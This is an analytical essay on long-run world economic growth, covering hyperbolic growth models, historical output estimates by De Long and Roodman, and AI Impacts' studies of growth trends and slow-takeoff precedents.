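# AI Impacts on long-run economic growth and what it implies for AI

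## Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the estimates of past world output

AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. In 2019 and 2020 it published several short analyses of how world output has grown over thousands of years. They bear on a decades-long debate among economists about whether the roughly steady growth of recent times is normal or a pause in a much longer acceleration. If growth has been speeding up for most of history, a further jump driven by AI would be less surprising than if the growth rate had always been constant.

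The usual measure of world output is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Its growth can be expressed as a doubling time, the number of years output takes to double. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) estimated that output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. The economist Bradford De Long's (1998) estimates in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* imply that output took about 6,000 years to double from its level in 10,000 BC.

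### The arithmetic of hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, whatever its size. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

A single equation covers both. Let Y stand for output and dY/dt for the speed at which output rises:

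dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

The constant a sets the overall pace. B is the scaling exponent, and it decides what kind of growth this is. Dividing both sides by Y gives the percentage growth rate, g:

g = aY^B

If B is zero, g equals a regardless of the size of the economy, so growth is exponential. If B is above zero, g rises as output rises. Doubling output doubles the growth rate when B = 1 and raises it by about 41% when B = 0.5.

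Any B above zero has an odd consequence. The formula reaches infinity at a finite date, the divergence date, and a short calculation gives the time left until then. Rearranging the equation shows how long each small step in output takes: dt = dY/(aY^(1+B)). Adding up those steps from today's output all the way to infinity gives

time left = 1/(aBY^B) = 1/(B·g)

The total time is finite because the later steps are so short. It depends only on the current growth rate and the exponent B. An economy growing at 3% a year would reach infinite output in 33 years if B = 1, and in 67 years if B = 0.5. As B approaches zero, this time increases without limit and growth becomes exponential.

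Suppose B = 1 and output takes 1,000 years to double. The growth rate is then twice what it was, so the next doubling takes 500 years, the one after that 250, then 125, and so on. These times add up to 2,000 years, so output would double infinitely many times within that period. The formula gives the same result, because the initial growth rate is 0.05% a year and 1/0.0005 is 2,000.

Real output can't be infinite, so the economy must leave the hyperbolic curve by the date at which the curve diverges. We can't infer from that date how or when this will happen.

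### Why a bigger economy might grow faster

The standard explanation is a loop in which more people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. Michael Kremer turned this into a simple model with two assumptions in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

Inventing a better plough costs the same however many farmers will use it, and once it exists they can all copy it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everybody benefits from all of them. Kremer therefore made the growth rate of technology proportional to population.

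The other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When income per person rises above a certain level, population grows. But land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output, and income per person falls back. Better technology eventually supports more people at the old standard of living.

Kremer wrote output as Y = Ap^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is below 1 because land is limited. Income per person, Ap^(α−1), stays constant only if population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Kremer thought one third was a generous figure for 1−α, the share of output that goes to land. At that value, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. If technology grows at the rate rp, where r is research productivity per person, population grows at the rate rp/(1−α). Its growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with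 B = 1. Because income per person is constant in this model, total output also grows hyperbolically with B = 1.

The result does not depend on B being exactly 1. Kremer also worked through a research equation from the economist Charles Jones. In one version, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, instead of the fixed percentage in the simple model. The population growth rate then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population. This rise is slower than in the simple model, but growth still accelerates and population still diverges.

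Population history fits the idea well over long periods. Kremer estimates that population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. Over the whole record, annual growth was roughly half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. This correlation could have other causes, since many other things changed along with population. Kremer's comparison of regions that had no contact with one another before 1500 is better evidence about the mechanism, though there are only a handful of such regions. Those that started with more people later had faster growth in technology and population.

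### The formula that ran out in November 2026

Kremer's test of the population record followed a November 1960 paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They had no economic model, but reasoned that people who communicate can join forces against nature, so a larger population might grow faster than a small one. In *News just in*, the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) explained the argument by contrasting people, who can think, with a colony of bacteria, which grows exponentially if it has unlimited food.

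They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

Here N is population, t is the year and t₀ is the divergence date. The best fit had K at 179 billion, k at 0.99 and t₀ at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. The scaling exponent, as defined above, is 1/k, or about 1.01. Because k is so close to 1, N is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀. For 1960, the full formula gives about 2.8 billion people, compared with 3.0 billion in Kremer's table.

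The precise day, Friday 13 November, was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that it was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen also noted that the paper's own equations had an error margin of five and a half years either way. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population.

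The formula did well for some time. Stuart Umpleby's page about the debate lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections began to falter only around 1993. But according to Roodman, the population growth rate had peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and it had halved by 2020. The formula implied growth of only about 1.7% in 1968, so the population was then growing faster than projected. By 1990 the formula implied 2.7%, while Kremer's table shows growth of 1.8% a year through the 1980s. Because the population had built up a lead earlier, the formula's projection did not overtake it until the middle of the 1990s.

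After that, the formula's predictions quickly diverged from the actual population. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculated that the formula implied a population that doubled every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. It gives a little over 200 billion people at the start of 2026. The actual figure is about 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

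Most journalists who wrote about the paper around the predicted date treated it as a failed prophecy. DeGeurin called the estimate "dead wrong" and noted that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births. Cohen argued that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That choice is central to the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates as societies grow richer, and Kremer's fuller model includes it.

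Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objected to this reading. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, who meant it partly to show that extrapolating a fixed model of a system that can regulate itself is hopeless. The 1960 paper supports this to a fair extent. It ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social control on fertility, and calculating that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate by about half. The global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level, as Shendruk noted, and no central control caused the fall.

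The population is still growing, but perhaps not for long. The United Nations projected in 2024 that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News) reported in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026) that an August 2026 paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author puts the peak at 9 billion in 2056.

### How De Long estimated past output

We cannot infer what output will do from the end of the population trend. Roodman observed that growth in total economic activity has slowed less than population growth. Output and population grew almost together for most of history, but they diverged in the last century or so because people had fewer children and grew richer. Testing whether the economy has accelerated therefore requires output figures, which no one recorded for most of the past.

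Few researchers have tried to fill the gap. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for the book *What We Owe the Future*, considers only two sets of long-run estimates to be close to good practice: De Long's and the Maddison Project's, which continues the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. AI Impacts used De Long's series.

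De Long estimated past world output by multiplying the number of people by a guess at income per person. He took the population figures from Kremer, who had compiled them from earlier authors. The figures from about 200 BC onwards rest largely on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and the earlier ones on archaeology and anthropology. De Long remarked that most long-run population estimates agree closely, but that this does not make them correct.

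De Long used Maddison's estimates for income after 1820. No comparable estimates existed for earlier dates, so De Long extrapolated from a pattern in the later data. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew faster when income was higher, and an extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. De Long assumed that this relationship also held in earlier centuries and used it to estimate income from population growth, so slow population growth implied low income.

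When De Long reprinted the paper in 2014 on the website of Equitable Growth, an economic research organisation, he added a passage joking that, lacking data, "we can make data up out of thin air". His reasoning is sensible enough. A pre-industrial population with plenty of food doubles about every generation, as European settlers in the Americas did, or grows by around 2.5% a year. Between 5000 BC and 1345 the world's population grew by only 0.07% a year, so most people must have had barely enough to live on. Skeletons give some independent support for this, since adult men in the pre-industrial past averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 today.

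De Long also adjusted for new kinds of goods. About three quarters of world spending now goes on things that did not exist in 1800, and ordinary price comparisons miss what this variety is worth. To allow for it, De Long multiplied the growth of income since 1800 by four, a choice he called "somewhat arbitrary". The adjustment raises the estimated growth of world output between 1500 and 2000 from about 176-fold to about 700-fold. De Long published both versions, as well as one that holds income at $115 per person for every year before 1500.

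In that last version, early GWP is simply population multiplied by a constant. The preferred version is not far from it:

| | 10,000 BC | 1500 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 4 | 425 | 6,272 |
| Income per person (1990 dollars) | 93 | 138 | 6,539 |
| GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) | 0.37 | 58.67 | 41,017 |

From 10,000 BC to 1500, population rose 106-fold and income per person only about 1.5-fold. Output doubled a little more than seven times. Rising income accounts for about half of one doubling, and population growth accounts for the rest. After 1500, rising income contributes more than population growth. De Long inferred the small changes in early income from population growth, so they are not separate evidence. For example, the lowest income in the table, $89 in 1300, follows a century in which the population series does not grow.

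The level of early output is even less certain. Roodman also started from 4 million people in 10,000 BC, but used Maddison's subsistence figure of $400 per person a year, which gave a starting GWP of $1.6 billion, more than four times De Long's. If estimates of output per person are wrong by the same factor throughout the period before 1500, the doubling times don't change. Those depend almost entirely on population, so the case that output accelerated before 1500 rests mostly on population estimates.

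## What AI Impacts concluded from the historical record

AI Impacts now lists only one researcher, its co-founder Katja Grace. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California. Grace has led its survey of AI researchers four times, most recently in 2024. As of April 2026, the newest post on its blog was from October 2025 and explained the survey's methods.

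AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* has no date or named author, but it was probably published around March 2019. Its one footnote quotes Wikipedia as of 6 March 2019, the same day AI Impacts published *AI conference attendance* (2019), which is next to it in the organisation's list of articles. The underlying work may be older, since the latest figure in the article is for 2013.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and former AI Impacts contributor, may have contributed to the AI Impacts analysis, though the evidence only hints at this. Scott Alexander's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (April 2019) discussed the same pattern and credited Christiano with most of the good ideas. A reply in the comments links to a similar graph "by Paul".

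### The data and the graph

AI Impacts took De Long's estimates of past output and added a figure for 2013 from the CIA World Factbook. It had not studied the estimates in depth but thought them plausible. The economist Robin Hanson had complained about the population figures from before 10,000 BC, but those figures did not seem to affect the overall conclusions.

AI Impacts used the version of De Long's estimates that doesn't adjust for new kinds of goods. This substantially lowers estimated recent growth, from an average of about 2.8% a year between 1800 and 2000 to about 2.1%.

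The graph has the logarithm of GWP on the horizontal axis and doubling time on the vertical axis. Exponential growth would appear as a flat line. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling of output divides the doubling time by 2^B, so if both scales are logarithmic, the points fall on a straight line that slopes downwards with steepness B.

The graph has output on its horizontal axis instead of dates, which avoids a problem with Alexander's graph. Alexander had plotted doubling times against the number of years before 2020, also on a logarithmic scale. When a commenter redrew that graph with 2050 and 2100 in place of 2020, a straight line passed close to the most recent points as well. How sharply growth seems to break from its trend around 1960 therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of year. Plotting against output has a smaller problem, because growth rates come from the same output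 estimates. An estimate that is too high makes the economy look both bigger and faster-growing. This could distort parts of the line, but hardly the whole slope, since output rose tens of thousands of times over.

AI Impacts called a constant growth rate a poor model because growth rates range over five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. That range looks too wide. In De Long's preferred series, growth averaged about 0.0003% a year between one million and 300,000 BC and peaked at just under 6% in the 1950s and 1960s, about 19,000 times as high. Leaving out everything before 10,000 BC reduces the range to about 1,000-fold, which is still far too wide for a constant rate.

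### How fast growth rose with output

AI Impacts found that doubling the size of the economy multiplied its absolute growth (dY/dt, the output added each year) by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, or between 2.8 and 3.4. The multiplier is 2 under exponential growth and 2^(1+B) in general, so this finding implies that B is between 0.5 and 0.75. The percentage growth rate therefore rose by between 41% and 68% each time output doubled.

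AI Impacts reported no fitting procedure or margin of error for its range of 0.5 to 0.75, so the range could come from a statistical fit or just from slopes that looked reasonable on the graph.

A rough check gives a similar answer. In De Long's preferred series, output took about 6,000 years to double up to 4000 BC and 12.6 years to double up to 1970. Between those dates, output rose about 16,000-fold and the doubling time fell about 480-fold. A straight line through the two points has B = log 480 / log 16,000, or 0.64. Using 2000 as the later date lowers B to 0.54, because the latest doubling had by then taken 17.6 years. Keeping 1970 but removing the adjustment for new goods, which we assume was spread evenly from 1800 to 2000, raises B to about 0.7. All three values are within AI Impacts' range, but they span most of it, depending on the end date and whether output is adjusted for new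 goods.

AI Impacts also wrote that the growth rates of the economy and population increase "roughly linearly" with their size. Taken literally, this would mean B = 1, which contradicts AI Impacts' own range. The claim can't be right for output over the whole record. If the growth rate had risen in proportion to output, the doubling time would have fallen from 6,000 years in 4000 BC to less than five months by 1970. The claim fits population better, since von Foerster's curve had an exponent of 1.01.

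### When the formula reaches infinity

According to AI Impacts, extrapolating the model from a time when the economy grows by 1% a year gives infinite growth after about 200 years. The formula for the time left, 1/(B·g), confirms this for the lower end of the range, but the upper end gives only 133 years. At 3% growth, which is closer to the recent pace, the time left is much shorter:

| Annual growth at the start | B = 0.5 | B = 0.75 | B = 1 |
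|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 years | 133 years | 100 years |
| 3% | 67 years | 44 years | 33 years |

These are not forecasts, and AI Impacts remarked that infinite growth seems impossible. There is also a reason to distrust the 200-year figure. In De Long's preferred series, output grew by 0.6% a year in the second half of the eighteenth century and 1.5% a year in the first half of the nineteenth. Growth therefore passed 1% a year a little over 200 years ago, or somewhat later without the adjustment for new goods. An extrapolation made at that time would have shown output approaching infinity at about the present day, but output is growing by a few percent a year.

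AI Impacts also reported the dates of divergence implied by the trend at various times in the past. Growth between about the years 0 and 500 implied a date between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 implied one around 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 implied one in the later twentieth century. AI Impacts gave no dates for 1000 to 1300, when De Long's output figures rise for a century and then fall for two.

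It sounds impressive that starting points spread over nearly two thousand years should lead to divergence dates within about four centuries of each other. But the dates are hard to reproduce. Suppose that output has just doubled in D years. Each later doubling takes 1/2^B times as long as the one before it, and adding them all up gives

time left = D/(2^B − 1)

Applying this to De Long's figures gives the following divergence dates, rounded to the nearest decade. The adjustment for new goods does not affect these dates, because every doubling in the table ended by 1800.

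| Year reached | Length of latest doubling | B = 0.5 | B = 0.75 | B = 1 | AI Impacts' date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,279 years | 3590 | 2380 | 1780 | 1700 to 2000 |
| 1000 | 958 years | 3310 | 2400 | 1960 | around 2100 |
| 1700 | 261 years | 2330 | 2080 | 1960 | later 20th century |
| 1800 | 133 years | 2120 | 1990 | 1930 | later 20th century |

In these four cases, the published dates fit an exponent (B) between about 0.8 and 1 better than one between 0.5 and 0.75. AI Impacts may have used a higher exponent here than for the 200-year figure, or it may have measured growth differently. The dates are very sensitive to B. In an extrapolation from the year 500, changing B from 1 to 0.5 moves the date at which the curve reaches infinity by 1,800 years. The agreement between the dates is therefore weak evidence that growth followed a single curve.

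### The slowdown after 1950

AI Impacts acknowledged the biggest problem with extrapolating the trend, which is that growth fell well behind it over the twentieth century and had slowed in the last 50 years. In De Long's preferred figures, the fastest doubling ended in 1970 and took 12.6 years, and the doubling that ended in 2000 took five years longer. If growth had stayed on the curve after 1970, with B = 0.5, the next doubling would have taken about nine years and output would have reached infinity around 2000.

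AI Impacts considered a demographic explanation. It wasn't sure whether growth had sped up because the economy became larger or because the population did. If population was the cause, the demographic transition makes a profound slowdown likely, and doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility. Even 10 to 20 years seems optimistic, since De Long's well-fed populations doubled only about once a generation.

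AI Impacts suggested that limits of this kind might change if machine intelligence can substitute for human labour, but it did not develop the idea or estimate its effect. It also said that economists seemed to have studied the slowdown extensively, and that it had not reviewed their work.

AI Impacts was unsure how much weight historical trends deserve in predicting the future, and whether the long acceleration or the recent stagnation is the better guide. It concluded only that extrapolating from history is "consistent with extreme increases in the growth rate". The evidence supports that claim, but it doesn't support a particular date or probability for growth speeding up again, and AI Impacts offered neither.

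### Has the economy ever taken off faster than "slow"?

A year later, AI Impacts used De Long's data to study a more precise question. People who worry about advanced AI often ask how quickly it will "take off", meaning go from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. But it is often unclear what would count as a takeoff.

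In 2018, Christiano suggested a test for slow takeoff that uses only world output. In a slow takeoff, output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins, an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling begins, and so on. "Slow" is relative, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), with Daniel Kokotajlo as corresponding author, asked whether it would be unprecedented for world output to double in n years without first having doubled in 4n years or less. It used the estimates of gross world product (GWP) on Wikipedia, which come mostly from De Long. For each date, it calculated the number of years, n, that output had taken to double, then checked whether output had ever doubled in 4n years or less before that doubling began.

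Smooth hyperbolic growth passes this test unless B is very high. Each doubling takes 2^B times as long as the next, so an n-year doubling directly follows one that took n × 2^B years. This is longer than 4n only if B is greater than 2. AI Impacts' earlier range of 0.5 to 0.75 and the value in Kremer's simple model, B = 1, are both well below 2.

With B = 0.5, for example, a four-year doubling would be followed by doublings of 2.8, 2, 1.4 and then 1 year. About ten years would pass between the start of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling, compared with six years if B = 1. So if the historical data fail the test, growth jumped by more than the long-run trend can explain, provided the estimates are right.

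AI Impacts found two failures. Output doubled in 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. AI Impacts was less sure of this older case because there are so few estimates from before 10,000 BC. It noted that the period seems to coincide with the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC.

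To check the older case, AI Impacts estimated how long output would have taken to double before farming. According to its footnote, output grew by $0.6 billion in the last 15,000 years of that period and had to grow by $1.8 billion to double, which would take about 45,000 years at that pace. Both amounts are ten times too large. De Long's figures are $0.31 billion for 25,000 BC and $0.37 billion for 10,000 BC, a rise of only $0.06 billion. The errors cancel out, and 45,000 years is still well over the limit of 24,000.

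AI Impacts also described a period that came close to failing the test. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. The period still passes because output doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200, though only by about 1% of output. Any earlier doubling also counts, and the period passes much more easily on one in De Long's series that took about 460 years and ended in 500 BC. AI Impacts thought this might be a different kind of case, since output had fallen between 1100 and 1300 and some of the later growth was a recovery.

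According to a note dated 13 May 2020, the spreadsheet behind the analysis is "temporarily wrong", and the note was still there after the last update in September 2020. However, the two exceptions do not depend on the spreadsheet's formulas, and recalculating them from De Long's figures gives the same result. The data are a bigger weakness, because both exceptions rest on a few guesses about population. If output in 4000 BC had been a quarter higher than De Long's figure, the exception between 4000 and 3000 BC would disappear. An error of that size is easy to imagine for a date so long before any census.

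The older exception is more robust, since it would take a far larger error to remove it. But I count the two as one precedent because both belong to the spread of farming. This precedent shows that growth can jump well beyond its previous trend. However, it took place over thousands of years in an economy that grew by less than 0.1% a year, so it provides little evidence about whether output could go from doubling in decades to doubling in one year.

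### The industrial revolution

The industrial revolution passes Christiano's test. In De Long's preferred series, output doubled in the 48 years up to 1850, and the fastest doubling completed before that took 133 years, or 2.8 times as long. Measuring from other years in the eighteenth century raises the ratio to about three. Both ratios are below the limit of four but well above the 1.4 to 1.7 that smooth growth would give with B between 0.5 and 0.75.

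In November 2020, AI Impacts addressed this question in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, but said it had not investigated it and had no considered view. It listed work by Roodman, Hanson and the researcher Ben Garfinkel, and added one observation of its own, that the industrial revolution appears "almost perfectly on trend" on a log-log graph of doubling time against output. It called this a "very crude analysis".

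AI Impacts gave several reasons why it matters for AI forecasts whether the industrial revolution departed from the long-run growth trend. If it was a highly improbable departure, specific developments of the time probably caused it, most obviously new technologies. That would suggest that new technology can sometimes change the growth of the whole world economy by itself. People also use the industrial revolution to gauge how large AI's effects could be. And if it began a new growth mode, an era with its own roughly steady growth rate, we might expect slower growth than a hyperbolic curve predicts until another mode begins.

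The crude result holds up, but it depends on the version of the data. A line drawn through De Long's preferred figures for 4000 BC and 1970 predicts that the doubling up to 1850 would take about 120 years. It took 48, so growth was well ahead of the trend. Without the adjustment for new goods, again spread evenly over the two centuries after 1800, the doubling takes about 100 years, and the redrawn line predicts almost exactly that long.

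But that second line fits the preceding centuries badly. It predicts that the doubling up to 1500 took about 280 years, but De Long's figure is 634. Growth had been far below the long-run trend and then caught up with it, so the industrial revolution could fit the line and still be a sharp break from the centuries just before it.

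## Whether growth sped up continuously or in separate steps

AI Impacts was right to reject a constant growth rate, but growth could have sped up in two very different ways. The rate may have risen gradually with the size of the economy, as the hyperbolic equation describes. Or it may have stayed roughly steady for thousands of years at a time, then jumped when people took up farming and again when they industrialised. Either way, growth rates would be far higher at the end of the record than at the start.

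### Adding chance to the hyperbolic equation

The hyperbolic equation has no room for plagues, wars or lucky inventions. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added them as random shocks. In the notation used so far, his equation is

dY/Y = (aY^B + δ)dt + σY^(B/2) dW

The left side is the percentage change in output over a very short time, dt. The term aY^B is the hyperbolic growth rate. The constant δ allows for steady losses, such as tools wearing out or people forgetting skills. In the last term, which is random, dW is a new shock at each instant and σ sets the size of the shocks.

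Because growth depends on the size of the economy, the effects of a shock last. A plague that cuts output also slows the growth that follows, and an early invention speeds it up. Roodman simulated twenty alternative histories, all starting from the estimated output of 10,000 BC. In one, output took off by 3000 BC, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000.

Roodman fitted the equation to 36 estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He calculated output by multiplying population by Maddison's income figures, and filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population. He rejected De Long's way of inferring early incomes because it relies on data from a time when many countries were escaping Malthusian limits. He also left out De Long's adjustment for new goods because goods had been improving before 1800 as well.

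The preferred fit uses one figure per decade after 1950, so that short-term ups and downs don't distort the long-run pattern. Other choices of data give somewhat different results:

| Data used | B | Median divergence date |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BC, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From one million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
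| From one million BC, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

The preferred estimate of B has a standard error of 0.05, which gives a 95% range of about 0.46 to 0.65. This overlaps the lower part of AI Impacts' range of 0.5 to 0.75. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both analyses rely on much the same population estimates for early times.

Roodman also checked whether errors in the old figures matter by raising or lowering them, with larger changes to older figures. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But because this check shifts all the figures in the same direction, it doesn't show what would happen if one early estimate were too high and the next too low.

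### The growth rate behind the 2047 date

The 95% range for the date when output diverges to infinity is 2047 plus or minus 16 years. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. But under the fitted equation, starting from output in 2019, the chance that output never diverges is about 1 in 10^69.

These odds apply only if the equation is right, and it already overestimated growth in 2019. With 28 years left and B = 0.55, the formula 1/(B·g) requires growth of about 6.5% a year. In Roodman's data, output grew by 2.9% in 2019 and by an average of 3.6% a year from 2010. Even the latest date in the range, 2063, requires growth of about 4.1% a year.

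The mismatch arises because the calculation uses the size of the economy in 2019 but not its actual growth rate. Starting from growth of 2.9% moves the divergence date to about 2081.

Roodman reposted the paper in May 2026 with data that still end in 2019, so growth since then can serve as a simple test. If output had followed a smooth path to divergence in 2047, it would have risen by about 68% between 2019 and 2026. The world economy instead shrank in 2020, rebounded in 2021 and has since grown by roughly 3% a year.

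### Was the industrial revolution a surprise?

Roodman tested the model more strictly by using only earlier data to predict each date's output. He fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there to 1820. Estimated output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated paths. When he repeated the test for other dates, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while the four figures since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

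Three very high results in a row are harder to attribute to chance than a single result at the 95th percentile, because the model treats shocks as independent. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably departed from the earlier pattern.

AI Impacts, however, had found the industrial revolution close to trend. The two results are compatible because AI Impacts compared the industrial revolution with a trend across the whole record, including the fast growth that came afterwards, while Roodman asked whether anyone could have predicted it from what came before.

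Roodman's equation fits the early part of the industrial revolution much better than the later part. If we ignore the random shocks and use the values he fitted to the whole record, the equation predicts that output would grow from $397 billion in 1700 to about $690 billion in 1820. His estimate of actual output in 1820 is $741 billion. Starting from 1870, the same equation predicts about $1.6 trillion in 1913, but his estimate is $2.8 trillion.

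AI Impacts' graph also makes departures from the trend look small. Its doubling times range from thousands of years to little more than a decade, so on a logarithmic scale a doubling that takes half as long as expected still falls fairly near the trend line.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed the main alternative in 2000. His model treats output over the past two million years as the combined result of three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each grows exponentially at its own rate. A faster mode starts out too small to notice but eventually outgrows the slower one and determines the growth rate of the whole economy. Hanson estimated that farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times as fast as the mode before it.

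Hanson, in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, wrote that output had doubled about every 15 years over the last century, about 60 times as fast as under farming. That implies that output doubled about every 900 years under farming. He thought the change to industry was still incomplete and that the doubling time was falling towards six years.

A six-year doubling time means growth of about 12% a year, and the world has not come close to that rate. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. The recent slowdown therefore counts against both Hanson's version of separate steps and Roodman's continuous curve. It counts less against the general idea of steps, which doesn't require industrial growth to reach any particular rate.

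Hanson also extrapolated the sequence. He concluded that, if the next transition resembles earlier ones, the economy could enter a new mode within a century and double about every two weeks or less (quoted in Holden Karnofsky, 2021, *A note on historical economic growth*). By Hanson's figures, the economy grows about 150 times as fast under industry at full speed as under farming, and another speed-up of that size would cut a six-year doubling time to two weeks.

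This is a lot to infer from two transitions. Karnofsky considered it a reasonable best guess but saw no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern. Roodman objected on theoretical grounds that Hanson's model, taken literally, implies that the seeds of every economic revolution, past and future, were already present two million years ago and only needed time to grow. The model has no mechanism by which the state of the economy produces the next growth mode.

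### How much do we know about growth before 1700?

The growth rate between the spread of farming and the industrial revolution would be the best evidence for choosing between the two views. It should have risen over those millennia if growth sped up continuously, and stayed roughly level if growth sped up in separate steps. Ben Garfinkel reviewed the data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found very little support for acceleration.

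Garfinkel first criticized the quality of the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. De Long reused Kremer's figures, and Roodman used the same 1978 atlas of world population as Kremer for this period, so the three series are not independent evidence about early growth. Roodman quotes the atlas's compilers, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who defended their figures but joked that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

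Garfinkel then took the figures at face value and tested whether the population growth rate had risen with population. Using data from 10,000 BC to 1700, he estimated that the exponent, B, was between roughly -0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, so the data are consistent with exponential growth. B became clearly positive only when he included data from about 1750 onwards.

The test doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth either, because the top of the interval reaches the bottom of AI Impacts' range. The result also depends on how much weight each estimate gets. When Garfinkel gave more weight to estimates that cover longer periods, B was clearly above zero for most end dates before the industrial revolution. But this was mostly due to a single estimate, of slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Without it, B was again indistinguishable from zero until about the industrial revolution.

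Including later data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2% a year. As Garfinkel pointed out, the same regression would still give a B well above zero, even though the growth rate had changed only once. Similarly, Roodman's statistical test strongly rejects constant growth throughout history, but it doesn't compare a continuous curve with one or two jumps.

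Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological evidence. Researchers can estimate changes in a region's population from the number of human remains, pieces of charcoal and other deposits that date from each period. Most of these series show a sharp burst of growth, which the researchers often link to the start of intensive farming, and in many the population then levels off or declines. This pattern looks more like separate steps than continuous acceleration. But when people change how they live, they also leave different things behind, so the number of deposits may be a poor guide to population. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that these series were almost useless for this question.

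### The replies from Christiano and Roodman

Paul Christiano, whose takeoff test appeared earlier, replied in the comments. He agreed that the population data for the years 1 to 1500 are very noisy and that discarding them removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. But he thought discarding them also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against it, because growth in that period was slower than a smooth curve would predict.

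Christiano also thought Garfinkel's regression was a poor way to look for acceleration, and preferred to compare growth over long periods. If the economy grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced 13,000-fold growth (5^(10,000/1,700)). Roodman's series shows about fivefold growth from the year 1 to 1700, but only 49-fold growth over the 10,000 years before. The earlier figure is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of more than 200.

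However, the calculation is very sensitive to the estimate for the year 1. Christiano noted that if growth between 0 and 1500 was only twofold, the implied earlier growth falls to about 100-fold, which is much more plausible. In Roodman's series, a constant growth rate from 10,000 BC to 1500 would require output of about $140 billion in the year 1, about 80% above the estimate of $78 billion. Roodman's measure of uncertainty for that date, taken from a database built for climate research, is plus or minus 75%, so an error large enough to remove the acceleration before 1500 is just outside that range.

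Garfinkel replied that a single unusually fast period might be chance, and that a regression that allows for noise is the right way to check. He added that the data are so bad that it hardly matters which method is better.

Christiano's other main argument was about simplicity. A model with three exponentials needs a growth rate for each era and a date for each change, so it should fit better than a single curve even if it is wrong. Yet he thought it fit the data after 1500 terribly. In Roodman's figures, growth rose over four centuries rather than jumping from one steady rate to another. It averaged about 0.2% a year from 1500 to 1700, 0.5% from 1700 to 1820, 0.8% from 1820 to 1870 and 2.1% from 1870 to 1913.

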